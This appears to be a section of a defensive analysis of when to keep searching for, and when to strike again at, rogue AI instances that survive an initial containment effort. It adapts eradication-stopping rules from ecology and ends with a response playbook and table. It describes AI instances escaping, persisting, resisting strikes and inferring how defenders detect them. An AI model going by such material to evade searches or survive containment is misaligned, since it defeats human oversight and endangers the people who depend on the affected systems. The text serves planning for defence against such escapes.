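In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) consider when managers should stop looking for an invasive plant. Managers can never be completely sure the plant is gone, because seeds can survive in the soil and surveys miss some plants. The researchers propose stopping when the expected cost of searching exceeds its expected benefit. For defenders, the benefit of one more search is the chance of finding a surviving AI instance multiplied by the loss they avoid by destroying it.

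Suppose one clean search would lower the chance of a survivor from 50% to 17%, and a second would lower it to 4%, a further drop of 13 percentage points. If the second search costs $1 million, it is worth doing when an escape would cost more than $1 million / 0.13, or about $8 million. The benefit comes from the roughly 13% chance of finding a survivor while defenders can still destroy it, since a clean search doesn't make anyone safer by itself.

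Further searches soon become harder to justify. The table is based on the assumptions that each search has an independent 80% chance of finding a survivor and that defenders can destroy whatever they find.

| Search | Chance of a survivor beforehand | Chance that the search finds it | Worth $1 million if escape costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | $2.5 million |
| 2 | 17% | 13% | About $8 million |
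| 3 | 3.8% | 3.1% | $33 million |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.6% | $160 million |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.13% | $780 million |

A high remaining chance that an instance survived doesn't always justify another search. If the searches cover only 70% of the likely places, there is a 23% chance of a survivor even after three searches find nothing. A fourth search of the same places has a 0.34% chance of finding one, so it would be worthwhile only if an escape would cost at least about $290 million. Searching the other 30% for the same price would have an 18% chance of finding one, and would be worthwhile if an escape would cost more than about $5.4 million.

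The Tokyo ant study applied the rule to actual costs. For each month in which no ants were found, it multiplied the chance that ants remained by the cost of repeating the campaign, then added the cost of monitoring so far. Monitoring cost about 40,000 yen a month at each site. Repeating the campaign would have cost about 60 times that monthly amount at one site and 88 times at the other. The expected total was lowest in months 33 and 36, when the chance that ants remained had fallen to about 5%.

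Continuing until that chance was 1% would have raised the expected cost by 24% at one site and 21% at the other. The researchers recommended it anyway, because monitoring was cheap and the cost of an escape was hard to estimate. That also seems sensible for defenders when they can keep searching without disrupting anyone.

The rule needs estimates that defenders may not have. Ramsey and colleagues object that the original method didn't account for uncertainty about detection and persistence. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* instead estimates the chance of presence from the pattern of past sightings. That method would be little help to defenders who had found only a few instances.

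### When the loss is extreme or unknown

Defenders can often decide how long to search without knowing precisely how much they would lose by stopping too soon. When the ant researchers varied the cost of stopping too soon from 25 to 200 times the monthly cost, the best stopping time changed by only five months at each site. In the 80% example, a loss ten times larger justifies only one or two more searches.

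A loss of $1 trillion would justify nine searches. After those searches, the calculated chance of a survivor would be below one in a million, but that figure should not be trusted because the search method may be unable to recognise the survivor at all. When the possible loss is extreme, defenders should spend more on different methods and on access to new places.

Decisions about strikes are much more sensitive to the size of the loss. The table uses invented costs and an 80% chance that each measure would destroy every survivor.

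| Measure and its cost | Strike if the chance of survival exceeds, for a $1 billion loss | For a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing access keys, $1 million | 0.125% | 0.00125% |
| Closing suspicious accounts, $50 million | 6.25% | 0.0625% |
| Shutting down a large network, $10 billion | Never | 12.5% |

If defenders treat the loss as infinite, the formula justifies every strike with any chance of working, however destructive. But drastic strikes are themselves extremely damaging. Nuclear detonations in space or an internet shutdown, which Vermeer examined, could harm people who depend on the damaged systems. A shutdown that only contained the survivors would also have a k far below 80%.

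*A safety rule approach to surveillance and eradication of biological invasions* warns that decisions based on expected costs can prove wrong and extremely expensive. Under a safety rule, decision-makers set a minimum chance of success and look for the cheapest way to meet it. This avoids putting a price on catastrophe, but someone still has to choose the minimum, and the available measures may all fall short of it.

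Another rule comes from the search for the ivory-billed woodpecker, a bird that may be extinct. *When Should You Stop Looking for a Possibly-Extinct Species?* describes a bird census in which finding an undetected species would be worth vastly more than the effort of another observation. The searchers stop once they have seen every recorded species at least twice. Under this rule, defenders would keep searching for rogue instances while any known instance had been seen only once. The rule would be dangerous after a search that found nothing, because no instance would have been seen only once, and defenders would stop even if some had survived.

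### The cost of striking without a positive test

Most of the damage from an untargeted strike would fall on legitimate users. In the earlier example of 100,000 cloud customers, there might be only one rogue instance left. Closing every account that one test flagged would have a 90% chance of stopping it, but would also close the accounts of about 1,000 legitimate customers, some of whom might run hospitals or emergency services.

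A government that strikes machines in other countries also has to explain why. RAND ran an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Its report, *Infinite Potential*, identifies attribution (establishing who was responsible) as a key need in shaping the international response. A government that disabled foreign machines without having found a rogue instance on them would struggle to show that it hadn't simply attacked another country.

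A second strike may also reveal how the defenders recognise rogue instances, because a surviving instance, or a thief controlling it, could infer this from what the strike disabled. Defenders would then have less reason to trust the same method in later searches. This risk is smaller if the strike doesn't depend on a detection method, for example if a company replaces every access key.

Instances that survive a second strike are also more likely to resist its method. Toksvang and colleagues describe early leukaemia relapses in which the cancer had mutations that affect how the maintenance drugs work. But this is a weak reason to leave the other instances alone. If one of twenty instances resists the second strike, one remains instead of twenty. The strike makes matters worse mainly if the resistant instance learns from it, gains computing power that the others were using, or was easier to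 trace through them.

#### The case for waiting and the case for acting

The best argument for waiting is that if a search finds survivors, it can also show where to strike and which measure would work. Defenders can then avoid harming bystanders and keep their other methods in reserve. Waiting makes most sense when the survivors grow slowly, searches are likely to find them, and the only available strike is destructive.

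The argument for striking again soon is that survivors are usually easiest to eliminate while they are few. Suppose there is a 31% chance that twenty instances survive and a 69% chance that none do. In the earlier model, waiting ten days lowers the chance that a strike destroys all twenty from 82% to 45%. The delay therefore adds 0.31 × 0.37, or about 11 percentage points, to the chance of escape.

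If a perfect search on day ten would show whether anything survived, waiting for it could avoid an unnecessary $10 million strike 69% of the time. The average saving is $6.9 million, so waiting is worthwhile only if an escape would cost less than about $60 million. A real search would miss some survivors, so the case for waiting is weaker. If the strike would do $1 billion of damage, though, it would be worth delaying unless an escape would cost more than about $6 billion.

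Defenders should probably use different rules for different measures. They can repeat easy, reversible measures, such as replacing keys, at short intervals without waiting for a positive test. They should close suspicious accounts when the estimated chance that an instance survived passes a threshold. Before taking measures that would seriously harm the public, they should normally require a confirmed survivor, evidence that the measure would reach it, and an expected loss from the survivor large enough to justify the damage.

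### What to do, in order

1. Before the first strike, defenders should list the places where instances could run and obtain permission to search them. They should measure detection rates with harmless planted instances of each important type and record what normal activity looks like. They should also prepare a second measure that fails for different reasons, and agree on thresholds and on who can order a strike. If both measures are ready and their combined damage is acceptable, they should consider using them together.

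2. During the strike, they should record which instances stop, when, and after which measure. They should save logs before cleaning machines where this wouldn't delay containment. Planted instances on machines that the strike is meant to reach can show whether it works there.

3. In the first hours afterwards, they should check that monitoring still works and examine disabled instances for logins, notes and links to other machines. They should then search each kind of place separately and estimate the chance of survival there. Scheduled low-cost measures should continue meanwhile.

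4. At intervals well below the fastest plausible doubling time, they should search again, include new planted controls, and try to reach places they haven't yet covered. After each search, they should update the chance of survival and choose the next action.

| Result | Next action |
|---|---|
| A confirmed running instance that a prepared measure can reach | Isolate it, save evidence, and strike it and any linked instances at once |
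| A confirmed instance that survived a measure meant to stop it | Switch to a measure that works differently |
| A dormant copy | Remove it and look for other copies and anything that could start them |
| An unconfirmed alarm | Run an independent check within hours, and isolate the machine if the harm would be small |
| Nothing found, but the search missed planted controls or monitoring was off | Repair the search and repeat it before lowering the estimate |
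| Nothing found, but coverage was poor | Seek access to the missing places, and strike there if the chance of survival passes the threshold |
| Nothing found, with good coverage and a chance of survival above the threshold for an available measure | Use that measure without waiting for a positive test |
| Nothing found, with the chance of survival below every threshold | Stop striking, but continue cheap surveillance and keep a second strike ready |
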